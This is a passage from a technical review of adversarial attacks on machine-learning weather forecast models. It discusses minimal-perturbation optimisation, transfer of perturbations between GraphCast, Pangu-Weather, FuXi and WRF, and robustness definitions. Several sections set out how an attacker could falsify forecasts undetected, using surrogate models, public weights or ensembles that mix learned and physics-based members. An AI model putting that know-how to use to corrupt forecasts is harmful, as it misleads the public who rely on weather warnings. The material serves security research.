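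Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, fix the change they want in the forecast and look for the smallest initial change that produces it. An attack with a perturbation budget does the reverse. Let the matrix S contain the sensitivity of each forecast quantity to each initial value, and let d be the desired change in the forecast. The problem is then

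minimise ‖δ‖ subject to Sδ = d.

If ‖δ‖ is the ordinary length and the rows of S are independent, the solution is

δ = Sᵀ(SSᵀ)⁻¹d.

In the toy forecast used earlier, small input changes a, b and c raise the wind by about 4a − 2b + c. The shortest change that adds 2.1 m/s is a = 0.4, b = −0.2 and c = 0.1. Minimising the sum of the absolute changes instead gives a = 0.525 and leaves b and c unchanged. The second approach suits an intervention that can reach only a few places, and would also suit an attacker who controls only a few instruments.

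The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum, which is not guaranteed for a gradient attack on a neural network. However, the method relies on the linear approximation.

Ohtsuka and colleagues tested the method on a physics-based model, SCALE-RM, in a standard experiment in which a bubble of warm air rises and produces rain. The model was a two-dimensional slice of the atmosphere with 40 columns and 97 levels. They obtained S by changing each of the 3,880 values in turn and rerunning the model, which took about four hours. Solving for the best change then took seconds.

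Ohtsuka and colleagues aimed to reduce the rain at every point to 90% of its original amount. When they ran the full nonlinear model with the computed changes, the rainfall came close to this target, but it deviated more when they aimed for 80%. The experiment left out turbulence and radiation, so it is far from a test on a real storm, and they note that nobody has yet controlled severe weather in the real world. The experiment does show that a physics-based model can also respond predictably to small, carefully chosen changes.

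Ueyama and colleagues developed guided diffusion, the gentler alternative to the GenCast attack described earlier, for the same purpose. Their loss was the average forecast rain in a box extending two degrees in each direction from the extreme. They set the strength of the change with a guidance scale instead of a fixed perturbation budget. They changed the state 12 hours after the forecast began, to allow time to set up an intervention. They left humidity unchanged because they expect interventions to take place over the open ocean, where evaporation quickly replaces any moisture removed.

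Ueyama and colleagues argue that their perturbations are physically more plausible than those of the original attack, which they say exploit artefacts of the model. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- Guided diffusion changed mainly the lower and middle atmosphere, where heavy rain forms, whereas the attack made its largest changes higher up.
- The attack moved GenCast's internal representation of the weather further from the one that real ERA5 states produce.
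- Guided perturbations at the stronger settings removed more rain than the attack when added to the input of GraphCast, which had played no part in computing them.

The internal representation is weak evidence, because guided diffusion uses GenCast itself to generate the altered state. GenCast is therefore likely to treat that state as normal even where the model is wrong about the atmosphere. The GraphCast test is more independent:

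| Perturbation | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 95% | 48% | 50% |
| Guidance scale 1,000 | 31% | 15% | 48% |
| Guidance scale 5,000 | 72% | 43% | 60% |
| Guidance scale 10,000 | 85% | 56% | 66% |

The attack kept half its effect, so it did not rely only on peculiarities of GenCast. The weakest guided perturbations did not keep a larger share of theirs. At stronger settings, guided diffusion did better than the attack, even though its perturbations were smaller. The results support treating the two methods as different in degree, rather than treating one as a physical intervention and the other as a model artefact.

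Both models also learned from ERA5, so they may share some errors. Ueyama and colleagues did not test the perturbations in a physics-based model. They explain that such models need balanced initial conditions and that unbalanced changes may quickly die away.

An intervention works only if the real atmosphere responds as the model predicts. An attacker manipulating a forecast only has to change the model's output and mislead its users, so they can exploit a model artefact that would make an intervention useless. Physical plausibility matters to the attacker only because it helps them avoid detection.

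### The argument that manipulation is easy

The argument from these results to easy manipulation has five premises:

1. Close to the analysis, there is an initial condition that leads to the forecast the manipulator wants.
2. A gradient search can find it quickly.
3. The required change is small enough to pass as analysis error.
4. The manipulator can compute the change before the analysis exists.
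5. The manipulator can get the change into the analysis.

Vonich and Hakim's result is evidence that a suitable initial condition exists, but only when the target is the true weather. The atmosphere reached that weather from a true state close to the ERA5 analysis, so an accurate model should have a good starting point near the analysis. There may be no such starting point for a false forecast. For example, when Deng and colleagues tried to move Hurricane Zeta's track by 755 km in GraphCast, no cyclone formed near the target.

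In another respect, the manipulator's task is easier, because a manipulator may need only one false value for one city, while Vonich and Hakim had to match the weather of the whole globe at 56 steps. The GenCast attack produced such values at many sites two days ahead. The premise therefore holds for many false forecasts a few days ahead, but not for every forecast a manipulator might want.

The search is quick for short forecasts. Vonich and Hakim's 32-day optimisations took about four hours each on one graphics processor. Judging by the number of model steps, the initial two-day fit took about 3% of that time, or seven minutes. Guided diffusion took 8.4 seconds per event.

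Long forecasts are harder to optimise because the gradient of a single forecast carries no usable signal beyond a few weeks in the mid-latitudes, according to *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026). Vonich and Hakim could go further because they had the true weather at every step and could extend a forecast that already followed it closely. A manipulator who has only a false outcome in mind would have to invent a plausible sequence of weather leading to it.

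The evidence is mixed on whether the changes are small enough for manipulation. Vonich and Hakim's changes were about as large as analysis errors, but they did not look for the smallest change that would work. The heat wave study required large changes in at least some places. The best support comes from the GenCast attack, whose typical changes were well below the assumed analysis error, although its budget also allowed larger local ones.

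**The manipulator can act in time.** Vonich and Hakim needed the true later weather as their target, so they could search for initial conditions only in hindsight. They say that finding such conditions in real time remains an open problem. A manipulator does not have this problem, because the target is an invented forecast. A manipulator who wants to hide a real storm can learn from an ordinary forecast that it is coming.

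The manipulator, however, has to compute the perturbation from a forecast of the initial condition, which will contain errors. In the linear approximation, the perturbation keeps a share of its effect equal to the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the forecast and true states.

Vonich and Hakim's results give a rough idea of how quickly a perturbation goes out of date. The correlation between their changes to the initial conditions for different start times fell to roughly a third within one to one and a half days. If an attack lost effect at the same rate, a perturbation computed for a state one to one and a half days old would still shift the temperature by about 8 K, a third of the 24.6 K average in the GenCast experiment.

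The real loss could be smaller, because a 12-hour forecast resembles the coming analysis much more closely than a day-old state does. Part of the fall in correlation probably reflects new analysis errors rather than changes in the model's sensitivity. Ueyama and colleagues computed their perturbations on a forecast state and added them to that same state. None of these studies directly tested adding such perturbations to the analysis that arrives 12 hours later.

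**The change can enter the analysis.** None of the research described here provides evidence for this premise. Vonich and Hakim, Whittaker and Di Luca, and Ueyama and colleagues all changed gridded states directly, as the published attacks do. Where instruments cover the area, accurate observations would agree with a correction toward the true state but conflict with a change toward a false forecast. Data assimilation could therefore treat two changes of the same size very differently.

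## Transfer between learned models and to physics-based models

Researchers tested nearly all the perturbations described so far on the model they had used to compute them. Transfer is the effect such a perturbation has on another model. If a change to the initial condition raises the forecast temperature by 10 K in the model it was made for and by 4 K in a second model, 40% of the effect has transferred.

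Transfer matters to an attacker who lacks the weights of a weather service's model. The attacker can compute a perturbation on a similar model, called a surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target.

Testing a pattern on other models also helps show whether a learned model is sensitive to it because the real atmosphere is, or because of a quirk in that one network. If the same pattern changes the forecast in several independently built models, including a physics-based one, the real atmosphere is probably sensitive to it too. The difference matters because better training could in principle remove a quirk, but a network that stopped responding to patterns that really steer storms would make worse forecasts.

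### Shared and model-specific sensitivity

The linear approximation shows how a perturbation can work very well on one model and only moderately on another. Suppose the gradient of a forecast quantity J is c + a in model A and c + b in model B. Both models share the part c, while a and b are peculiar to each, and all three are at right angles to one another. The best perturbation for A points along c + a. The share of its effect that transfers to B is

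‖c‖² / (‖c‖² + ‖a‖²).

If ‖c‖ = 3 and ‖a‖ = 4, a perturbation of length 1 along A's gradient changes J by 5 in A and by 1.8 in B. A perturbation of the same length along c changes J by 3 in both. An attacker who accepts a weaker effect on A can thus make the effect on B two thirds larger, but needs information from more than one model to find c.

Even a perturbation that transfers weakly can have a far larger effect than random noise. If B's gradient is as long as A's, the first perturbation has 36% of the largest possible effect on B. With 5 million input values, the largest possible effect is about 2,200 times the typical effect of noise, so the perturbation's effect is about 800 times that of noise.

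### GraphCast's optimised initial conditions in Pangu-Weather

The largest transfer experiment is in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Vonich and Hakim took the 732 initial conditions that had cut GraphCast's squared error at ten days by 86% and started Pangu-Weather from them. Pangu-Weather's average improvement peaked at 21% on day 4, and some of its forecasts got worse. GraphCast's squared error on day 4 fell by 62%, about three times as much.

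An earlier case had suggested much better transfer. In 2024, Vonich and Hakim optimised GraphCast's initial condition for the Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021, and the optimised condition improved Pangu-Weather's ten-day forecast about as much as GraphCast's. This suggested that model error played little part. The 732 later cases make the 2024 case look like an exception, so transfer results based on a single event call for caution.

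Part of the loss in transfer has technical causes. Pangu-Weather takes one atmospheric state as input, so it could use only one of the two that Vonich and Hakim had optimised. It has no inputs for vertical velocity or precipitation. Vonich and Hakim also had to interpolate from GraphCast's one-degree grid to Pangu-Weather's quarter-degree grid, and the two models have different biases. They did not measure how much each difference contributed.

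A map of how much the optimised temperature changes varied from case to case also faintly shows the corners and edges of GraphCast's mesh. The atmosphere has no such mesh, so at least a small part of the changes is an artefact of the network.

### Correcting the model instead of the initial condition

In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim asked how much the optimised changes had corrected errors in ERA5 and how much they had compensated for faults in GraphCast.

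For 36 start dates in 2017, they left the ERA5 initial condition alone and adjusted GraphCast's weights to fit the ten days of weather that followed. They used low-rank adaptation, a method developed for large language models, which adds a simple correction to a weight matrix W:

W′ = W + sBA.

Here s is a scaling factor, the matrix B has r columns, and the matrix A has r rows. A small r keeps the number of adjustable values low. For a matrix of 512 by 512 weights, a correction with r = 1 has 1,024 adjustable values instead of 262,144.

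Corrections to 64 matrices, with about 90,000 adjustable values in total, reduced the squared error at ten days by 86%, about as much as Vonich and Hakim achieved by changing the initial conditions. Correcting a single matrix, with 1,536 adjustable values, reduced it by 71%. Each correction was fitted to a single date, so these are not general improvements to GraphCast. But because a small change to the model can improve a forecast about as much in hindsight as a change to the initial conditions, such an improvement is weak evidence that the initial conditions were wrong.

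Adjusting GraphCast's weights and initial condition together did not separate model error from initial-condition error. Vonich and Hakim varied the penalties so that nearly all the correction went into the weights at one extreme and into the initial condition at the other. Across the whole range, the typical error in 500 hPa height over ten days fell by 74% to about 80%.

They had expected Pangu-Weather to benefit most from a middle setting, where the weights would absorb GraphCast's faults and leave a cleaner initial condition. Instead, Pangu-Weather's average improvement rose steadily toward the initial-condition extreme. Between equal penalties and that extreme, it rose from 8% to 13%, while GraphCast's gain from the initial condition alone rose from 29% to 75%, so most of the extra benefit to GraphCast did not transfer.

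Finally, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate weight correction for each day of the forecast. This reduced GraphCast's squared error over the ten days by 87%, compared with 76% for a single weight correction and 79% for a changed initial condition. However, separate corrections have more freedom to fit the data, so they are more likely to overfit one particular sequence of weather. The result made Vonich and Hakim less certain that their earlier 30-day forecasts had revealed a longer limit to the atmosphere's predictability, even though those forecasts had used no weight corrections. They say they cannot tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins.

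### Keeping only the changes that help both models

To separate the two kinds of error, Vonich and Hakim added Pangu-Weather to the search. At every iteration, the program computed a possible change to the initial condition and another to GraphCast's weights. It kept the change to the initial condition only if both models' forecasts of 500 hPa height over ten days improved. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the program kept the change to the weights instead. Pangu-Weather received the new initial condition but none of the weight changes.

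The table shows the average reduction in the typical error of the 500 hPa height over ten days:

| Correction | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition, optimised for GraphCast alone | 79% | 14% |
| Initial condition, only changes that helped both | 31% | 21% |
| The same initial condition plus the weight correction | 75% | not applicable |

Restricting the change to what both models share greatly reduced its effect on GraphCast and somewhat increased its effect on Pangu-Weather. The gap between the two models narrowed from 64 to 10 percentage points, calculated before rounding. This pattern resembles the example with gradients.

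The 21% in this table is a larger improvement than the 21% in the study of 732 cases, because it is a reduction in typical error, while the earlier figure was a reduction in squared error on day 4 only. Reducing typical error by 21% reduces squared error by about 38%.

Only 17% of the first 200 proposed changes to the initial condition for each date passed the test, and 10% of the next 200. Some of the benefit may come from stopping early. Vonich and Hakim found that the unrestricted search, taken at the point where it helped Pangu-Weather most, did better than the restricted search on half the dates. If it went on too long, Pangu-Weather's forecasts could get worse while GraphCast's kept improving. The early steps apparently find changes that suit both models, and later steps increasingly fit GraphCast alone.

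The weight corrections are hard to interpret as faults in GraphCast. Used without the matching initial condition, they improved its forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse by day 5. Agreement between the models also does not prove that the initial condition moved closer to the truth, because both models learned from ERA5 and the test would not detect an error they share. Vonich and Hakim recommend checking the changes against independent observations and further models.

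### FuXi's fastest-growing errors in a physics-based model

A physics-based model provides a more independent test, because it was not trained on ERA5. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone in Machine Learning Weather*, ran such a test on 12 tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2023. For each cyclone, they used the learned model FuXi to compute a five-day CNOP, the perturbation within a size limit that changes the forecast most. They then added the same perturbations to the initial conditions of WRF, a physics-based model, run over the western North Pacific with 15 km grid spacing.

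The search could change wind and temperature, but not humidity or the surface variables, over a region from the equator to 60°N and from 100°E to 180°. It was designed to maximise the energy of the changes in a 10° by 10° box around the storm's forecast position five days later.

Pu and colleagues set the size limit at 0.4 m²/s², which they say is close to estimates of analysis error. If we read this as an average over the region and divide it equally between temperature and the two wind components, it corresponds to typical changes of about 0.3 K in temperature and 0.5 m/s in each wind component. Local changes can be much larger. In a 24-hour forecast test with the same limit, the wind changes near the storm's centre exceeded 2 m/s.

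At each step of the search, Pu and colleagues filtered all scales below two degrees (about 200 km) out of the gradient because FuXi does not resolve them reliably. This probably improved transfer, since learned and physics-based models treat fine detail very differently. Because of the filter, the results do not show whether WRF would respond to the fine-scale part of an unfiltered attack.

The clearest example is Typhoon Chanthu of September 2021. The unperturbed forecasts from FuXi and WRF stayed within 100 km of the real track for five days. With the CNOP added, the track moved by more than 1,400 km in both models by day five. In FuXi, the storm went west toward southern China instead of turning north. The perturbation had strengthened an area of high pressure north of the storm and weakened a trough over western China, both of which help steer the storm.

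The track shift in FuXi was strongly nonlinear in the size of the perturbation. A perturbation with a quarter of the original energy, and so half the typical amplitude, moved the track by less than 400 km. One with twice the original energy moved it by about 1,600 km, only slightly more than the original perturbation did.

Pu and colleagues compared the CNOPs with three alternatives: random noise of the same size, a mixture of noise and CNOP, and the actual errors of 36-hour FuXi forecasts. The CNOP produced the largest change in the target box for all 12 cyclones, in both FuXi and WRF. For Chanthu, the change was slightly smaller in WRF than in FuXi. They present the comparisons for the 12 cyclones in charts and state the size of the track shift only for Chanthu.

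Independent noise is a weak baseline because much of it is at fine scales and soon dies away. The 36-hour forecast errors are a stronger baseline because they have natural spatial patterns and such errors are normally larger than analysis errors. The CNOPs outgrew them in WRF, which is good evidence that a learned model can be used to find broad patterns to which a physics-based model is also unusually sensitive. A separate search with WRF itself would be needed to show that the CNOPs are the fastest-growing patterns in that model, as Pu and colleagues suggest when they call them physically optimal.

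WRF is also an imperfect model of the atmosphere. But it was developed separately from FuXi and calculates motion from physical equations, so the two are less likely to share an error than two networks trained on the same data.

### Learned and physics-based sensitivities for one cyclone

Another way to compare models is to look at their gradients. In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) did this for Xynthia, a cyclone that killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. They used SFNO, the second version of FourCastNet, to compute the gradient of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours into the forecast. They compared the result with maps that Doyle and colleagues had published in 2014, made with the adjoint of the physics-based model COAMPS.

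The two sets of maps looked very similar. In both, the wind would have strengthened most if a narrow band of moist air leading to the storm had been moister and the air on either side drier. The patterns for temperature and north-south wind also matched, although SFNO's were coarser and had lower peaks.

SFNO differed from COAMPS in two ways. It was far more sensitive to geopotential, which describes the height of the pressure surfaces, than to any other variable. Baño-Medina and colleagues found the same strong dependence for two typhoons. COAMPS calculates geopotential from other variables, so geopotential cannot be changed separately. SFNO was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical explanation for this. An attack on SFNO could exploit both sensitivities, but those parts of the perturbation might have little effect on a physics-based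 model.

Baño-Medina and colleagues then perturbed SFNO's initial condition in the direction of the gradient, scaling the perturbation to typical estimates of analysis error, with maximum values of about 1 K and 1 m/s. The kinetic energy over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and fell by about as much when they reversed the perturbation's sign. A change of that size would raise a 20 m/s wind to about 23 m/s or lower it to about 16 m/s. The near symmetry suggests that the linear approximation still worked reasonably well at 36 hours. When they moved the same perturbation 20 degrees to the west, the forecast hardly changed, so its position mattered as well as its size.

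Doyle and colleagues had perturbed COAMPS in a similar way. Winds strengthened in a similar pattern, but surface pressure changed more than in SFNO. This again suggests that SFNO has learned some relations between variables imperfectly.

The study supports the idea that much of the sensitivity is physical, but it covers one storm and compares the maps only by eye. The models also started from different analyses and used different variables and vertical levels. Xynthia was in SFNO's training data, though Baño-Medina and colleagues point out that it made up only about 0.01% of the samples. They did not put SFNO's perturbation into COAMPS, so the similarity of the maps does not measure how much of the perturbation's effect would transfer.

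### Why the results need not conflict

Vonich and Hakim found that initial conditions optimised with GraphCast reduced Pangu-Weather's forecast error only a little, whereas Pu and colleagues found that perturbations generated with FuXi moved a typhoon just as far in WRF as in FuXi. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the first study measured how much the error fell and the second measured how much the forecast changed.

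A perturbation's effect on a forecast can transfer fully from one model to another even when the improvement does not. Suppose an error in the analysis makes two models' temperature forecasts 3 K too warm. Model A's own errors add another 2 K and model B's subtract 1 K, so A is 5 K too warm and B is 2 K too warm. A change to the initial condition that cools both forecasts by 5 K removes A's error but leaves B 3 K too cold, which is worse than before.

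An attacker needs the forecast to change in the intended direction, whether or not it becomes more accurate. The 21% improvement in Pangu-Weather is therefore a poor estimate of how well an attack on GraphCast would transfer. The attack could transfer considerably better than that figure suggests, but Vonich and Hakim did not report how much Pangu-Weather's forecasts changed.

The searches also differed in how closely they had to fit a target. To reproduce ten or more days of global weather, an initial condition has to compensate for many small faults in the model, and those faults differ from one model to the next. A CNOP only has to produce a large change near one storm. The study of 732 cases did not filter or penalize fine-scale changes, whereas Pu and colleagues removed them. Baño-Medina and colleagues used a single gradient at a short lead time, so the perturbation was not adapted to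 SFNO through a long search.

The results suggest that learned models share much of their large-scale sensitivity with physics-based models, and that each network also has some sensitivity of its own. A longer and less restricted search for perturbations makes more use of this network-specific sensitivity.

A change to the initial conditions that improves a physics-based forecast is not necessarily a correction to the analysis either. As Vonich and Hakim recount, meteorologists in the 1990s used adjoints to find the changes that would most have reduced the error of a two-day forecast. Isaksen and colleagues showed in 2005 that different measures of error led to very different changes with similar benefits, and that the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

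### Tests of attacks on a second model

Vonich and Hakim aimed for the weather that occurred, Pu and colleagues sought the largest change in any direction, and Baño-Medina and colleagues mapped sensitivities. None of them carried out an attack, so their results show what might transfer, but not whether a perturbation designed to produce a chosen false forecast would.

The only direct test of transfer appears to be the one by Ueyama and colleagues described earlier. Perturbations computed on GenCast with the attack by Imgrund and colleagues removed 48% of the rain from GraphCast's forecast, about half as much as from GenCast's.

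That share may be higher than an attacker could usually expect. Google DeepMind developed both models, trained them on ERA5 and gave them similar internal meshes. The forecasts covered only 12 hours, and the perturbations may have been much larger than in the original attack. Rainfall also cannot fall below zero, so if a perturbation was twice as strong as needed to remove the rain in GenCast, the excess would not show in the result. A 48% reduction in GraphCast would then be closer to a quarter of the perturbation's full effect on GenCast than to half.

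Ueyama and colleagues tested the removal of rain, so it remains unknown whether a perturbation that adds a false storm to one model's forecast would also add one to another's. Other attack studies do not answer this question. Arif and colleagues attacked only FourCastNet. Deng and colleagues attacked two models with FABLE but computed separate perturbations for each, and they describe attacks without full access to the model as future work.

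No published study seems to have tested an adversarial perturbation in a physics-based model. Pu and colleagues have shown that such a test is practical. A researcher could compute a targeted perturbation with FuXi, filter out its fine scales, add it to WRF and compare its effect with that of random perturbations of the same size and scale.

### Attacking without the weights

An attacker without the weights could try to learn from the target's responses, but a weather service runs its model too rarely for an ordinary trial-and-error search. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the attacker would probably need a universal perturbation, one that works on many days. There is little sign that a strong one exists. Vonich and Hakim's average perturbation barely improved GraphCast's forecasts, although they had not optimised it to work on every day and were trying to make forecasts more accurate,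 not less.

The other option is to attack a surrogate model. Imgrund and colleagues did not try to train one, and they expect training to be slow because the attacker cannot choose the target's inputs.

In some cases, an attacker would not have to train a model. NOAA's AIGFS and Canada's GEML both build on GraphCast, whose weights are public. Deng and colleagues use the term "grey-box access" for such partial knowledge of a model. A perturbation would probably transfer better from GraphCast to a fine-tuned version of it than to Pangu-Weather, because the two versions share an architecture and most of their training. Nobody appears to have tested this, although it may be the most relevant case in practice.

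The experiment with two models also suggests that a surrogate attack on a model with secret weights might work better if the attacker kept only the changes that work on several public models. Vonich and Hakim's program needed only Pangu-Weather's forecasts and not its gradients, which the official software does not provide. It ran up to 400 ten-day forecasts for each date, which is feasible with a model on the attacker's own computer but would take 200 days with a service that runs twice a day. Vonich and Hakim did not try the resulting initial conditions on a third model, so there is no evidence yet that changes that work on two models will also work on another.

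Transfer to physics-based models matters most where a forecasting service combines them with learned models. In NOAA's hybrid ensemble, half the members are physics-based. If those members all forecast correctly, a perturbation that affected only the learned members could not raise a false storm's probability above 50% or lower a real storm's probability below 50%. To move the probability past 50%, an attacker would need a perturbation that also affects the physics-based members. The broad patterns that Pu and colleagues found with FuXi are the best candidates so far.

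## What carries over from research on image classifiers

Attacks on weather models came out of a decade of research on image classifiers, as did most explanations of why such attacks work. Some lessons from that research apply to forecasts, but others assume that a tiny change to the input leaves the correct output unchanged. That is true of pictures but not of the atmosphere, where small differences can grow into different weather.

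### An altered picture keeps its label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that slight changes to the pixels of a picture could make a network misclassify it, and this worked on every picture they tried. With AlexNet, a leading network of the time, the typical change was 0.65% of the brightness range. On handwritten digits, perturbations of about 6% of the range reduced accuracy to zero, while networks still classified half the digits correctly under random noise about 16 times larger. Many of the perturbations also fooled networks trained with other settings or on other pictures.

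Szegedy and colleagues state the assumption that a small perturbation cannot change what a picture shows. Under that assumption, the classifier's label should stay the same, and a changed label counts as a failure.

A small change to the atmosphere, by contrast, can change the later weather. If the air around a typhoon were half a degree warmer, the storm might take a different path, and a forecast that ignored the difference would be wrong. When an attack changes a forecast by 10 K, part of that change may be how the real atmosphere would respond to the altered state, and only the rest is model error.

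Someone who tampers with an analysis changes the data but not the atmosphere. Even a perfect model would then give a false forecast, because it would correctly compute the weather that follows from a false state. Better models can remove only the part of an attack's effect that the real atmosphere would not show if it started from the altered state. Preventing the rest requires keeping false data out of the analysis.

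### Too much sensitivity and too little

Even image classifiers can respond too little to changes in their input. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 so that people read it as a 5, and overly insensitive classifiers still labelled it a 3. They also tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits that they altered by hand within that limit, the network agreed with human readers only 12% of the time. The guarantee caused these errors by keeping the network's answer the same when the true digit had changed.

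Learned weather models may well respond strongly to some adversarial perturbations and also respond too weakly to very small ordinary errors. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compares 50-member ensembles from four learned or hybrid models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the differences between members grew at a realistic rate. At 400 km, the hybrid model NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's wind variance, and its variance stayed lower.

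A model that is more sensitive to small differences does not necessarily forecast better. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks on its own. Small differences grew much faster in the 1-hour network than in the 24-hour one, so its behavior was closer to that of a physics-based model. But its forecasts of the 500 hPa height stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network. In physics-based models, the fastest early growth occurs where it is raining, but here it did not necessarily do so.

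### A definition of robustness for forecasts

A definition that suits forecasting has to compare two responses. Let F_t(x) be the model's forecast from state x at lead time t, and A_t(x) the state the real atmosphere would reach from x. For a perturbation δ, the mismatch is

m(δ) = ‖[F_t(x + δ) − F_t(x)] − [A_t(x + δ) − A_t(x)]‖.

The model is robust at x if m(δ) ≤ τ for every δ within the perturbation budget. Anyone who uses the definition has to state the budget, the lead time, the forecast quantity and the tolerance τ, for example 2 K for the temperature over a city after two days.

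For a picture, the second bracket is zero, which gives the usual definition. For a small perturbation δ of the atmosphere, the mismatch is approximately ‖(M_F − M_A)δ‖, where M_F and M_A are the derivative matrices of the model and the atmosphere. A robust model can have a large M_F if M_A is large in the same directions. The definition does not measure accuracy, since a model whose forecasts are always 3 K too warm can still respond correctly to every perturbation.

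Nobody can run the atmosphere twice, so in practice a physics-based model must replace A. If that model's response is wrong by at most κ, the measured mismatch is also wrong by at most κ, and the test cannot reliably detect faults smaller than κ in the learned model.

### A fork in the track and a quiet high

Suppose a cyclone will turn west if the steering wind is more than 0.5 m/s stronger than the analysis shows, and will otherwise go north. The two tracks are 1,000 km apart after five days, so a perturbation that adds 1 m/s to the steering wind should move the forecast storm by 1,000 km. With a tolerance of 200 km, a model that moves the storm 900 km in the right direction passes and one that moves it 50 km fails, although the second model would look far more robust by the standard used for image classifiers.

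The forecasts of Typhoon Chanthu came close to this case. The same perturbation moved the predicted track far off course in both FuXi and WRF. Both models failed by the standard used for image classifiers, but the size of FuXi's response looks about right compared with WRF's.

Very close to the fork, a fixed tolerance is too strict. If the model's storm turns at 0.6 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s, a perturbation of 0.55 m/s produces a mismatch of 1,000 km, even though the model is nearly correct. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem. If the error in the analysed steering wind has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the perturbation should raise the probability of a westward track from 16% to 54%. In the model, the probability rises from 12% to 46%. The increases of about 38 and 34 percentage points agree well.

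Under a large, slow-moving high-pressure system, small changes usually have little effect on the temperature two days later. If a perturbation should change that temperature by 0.2 K but changes the model's forecast by 10 K, the model fails under any sensible tolerance. The true response is so small that the definition used for image classifiers gives almost the same result. Days like this are therefore good for finding faults in a network, but the published attack results are not separated by weather situation.

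The atmosphere's true response to the perturbations in Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast is unknown. Those perturbations, typically less than 0.1 m/s, raised the forecast wind by an average of 30.7 m/s. In the study of the cyclone Xynthia, changes of up to about 1 m/s and 1 K raised the wind in SFNO by only about 3 m/s. The contrast suggests that much of GenCast's response went beyond what the atmosphere would do, but the two experiments differ in model, weather, lead time and search method. To test this, researchers would have to run a physics-based model from the same perturbed states.

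### Attacks that recompute the right answer

Researchers who study simpler physical systems train networks called neural operators to replace a numerical solver for an equation. They can still run the solver on any altered input to get the right answer and compare the network's output with it. The original FourCastNet is built on a type of neural operator.

Sun (2025), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, compared three goals for an attack. With F for the network and G for the solver, the attack can maximise

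- ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖, the change in the network's output,
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x)‖, the distance from the original solution, or
- ‖F(x + δ) − G(x + δ)‖, the distance from the solution for the altered input.

If the network were perfect, the last quantity would always be zero, while the other two could still be large. One test used Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional description of a fluid in which waves steepen. The table shows the average distance between the network and the recomputed solution after attacks on 50 inputs:

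| Goal of the attack | Smallest budget | Budget eight times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Change the network's output | 0.103 | 0.099 |
| Move away from the original solution | 0.102 | 0.091 |
| Move away from the recomputed solution | 0.131 | 0.726 |

With the first two goals, a larger budget did no more real damage, presumably because the attacks found changes that the solver also responded to. The difference was less extreme for two-dimensional fluid flow, where the three goals produced distances of 191, 89 and 325 at the largest budget.

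The most damaging perturbations for Burgers' equation and the two-dimensional flow also had visibly finer patterns. Sun's analysis suggests that the network and the solver can share their strongest responses and differ more in finely oscillating ones. This fits the evidence that learned and physics-based weather models share much of their large-scale sensitivity. The attacks on weather models described so far do not recompute the right answer for the perturbed input, so they may have missed the perturbations that best reveal a network's own errors. Recomputing it for a global model would take a lot of computation. Sun's method also needs gradients through the solver, which take a lot of memory, and Sun did not test it on three-dimensional problems.

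Zhang and colleagues recomputed the correct answers for the perturbed inputs in one of their five fields. They moved the atoms of methane molecules by about 1%, then used a quantum-mechanical simulation to calculate the true energies and forces for the new positions. The network's errors were still largest under the sign method, so in that case the network was at fault. They had no comparable way to recompute the weather in the FourCastNet test.

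Without this step, a correct response can look like a failure. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four networks that predict flow and pressure in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. Changing three inputs by up to one standard deviation altered one network's prediction by more than 30% in 94.5% of cases, compared with 1% for random changes. But they describe the damage as a difference from the original prediction. In three of the four networks, every successful attack on a single input changed the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid, which affects the real flow. If the speed rises from 4.5 to 4.8 m/s, for example, pressure differences should grow by roughly 14%, since they increase approximately with the square of the speed. Part of the change counted as damage was therefore probably a correct response to the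 new inputs.

*Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), a follow-up, takes the failure of random changes as confirmation that the weakness is structural. Comparing random with adversarial changes shows that the direction of a change matters, but a perfect model of a system with a few sensitive directions would give the same result. Roy and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently accurate network inherits the sensitivity of the system it imitates. They treat this as an unavoidable vulnerability, but a weather model also has to reproduce the atmosphere's sensitivity to be accurate.

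### Many small effects that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that classifiers are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs, which lets many tiny changes add up. The paper demonstrated this with a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction given by the classifier's weights, raised the error rate to 99%.

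Small effects add up in any forecast model with many inputs, including physics-based models, which is why adversarial perturbations have a square-root-of-n advantage over random noise. The experiments on FourCastNet and GenCast are consistent with this. Such a buildup does not show that the model's response is wrong, because small effects also add up in the real atmosphere.

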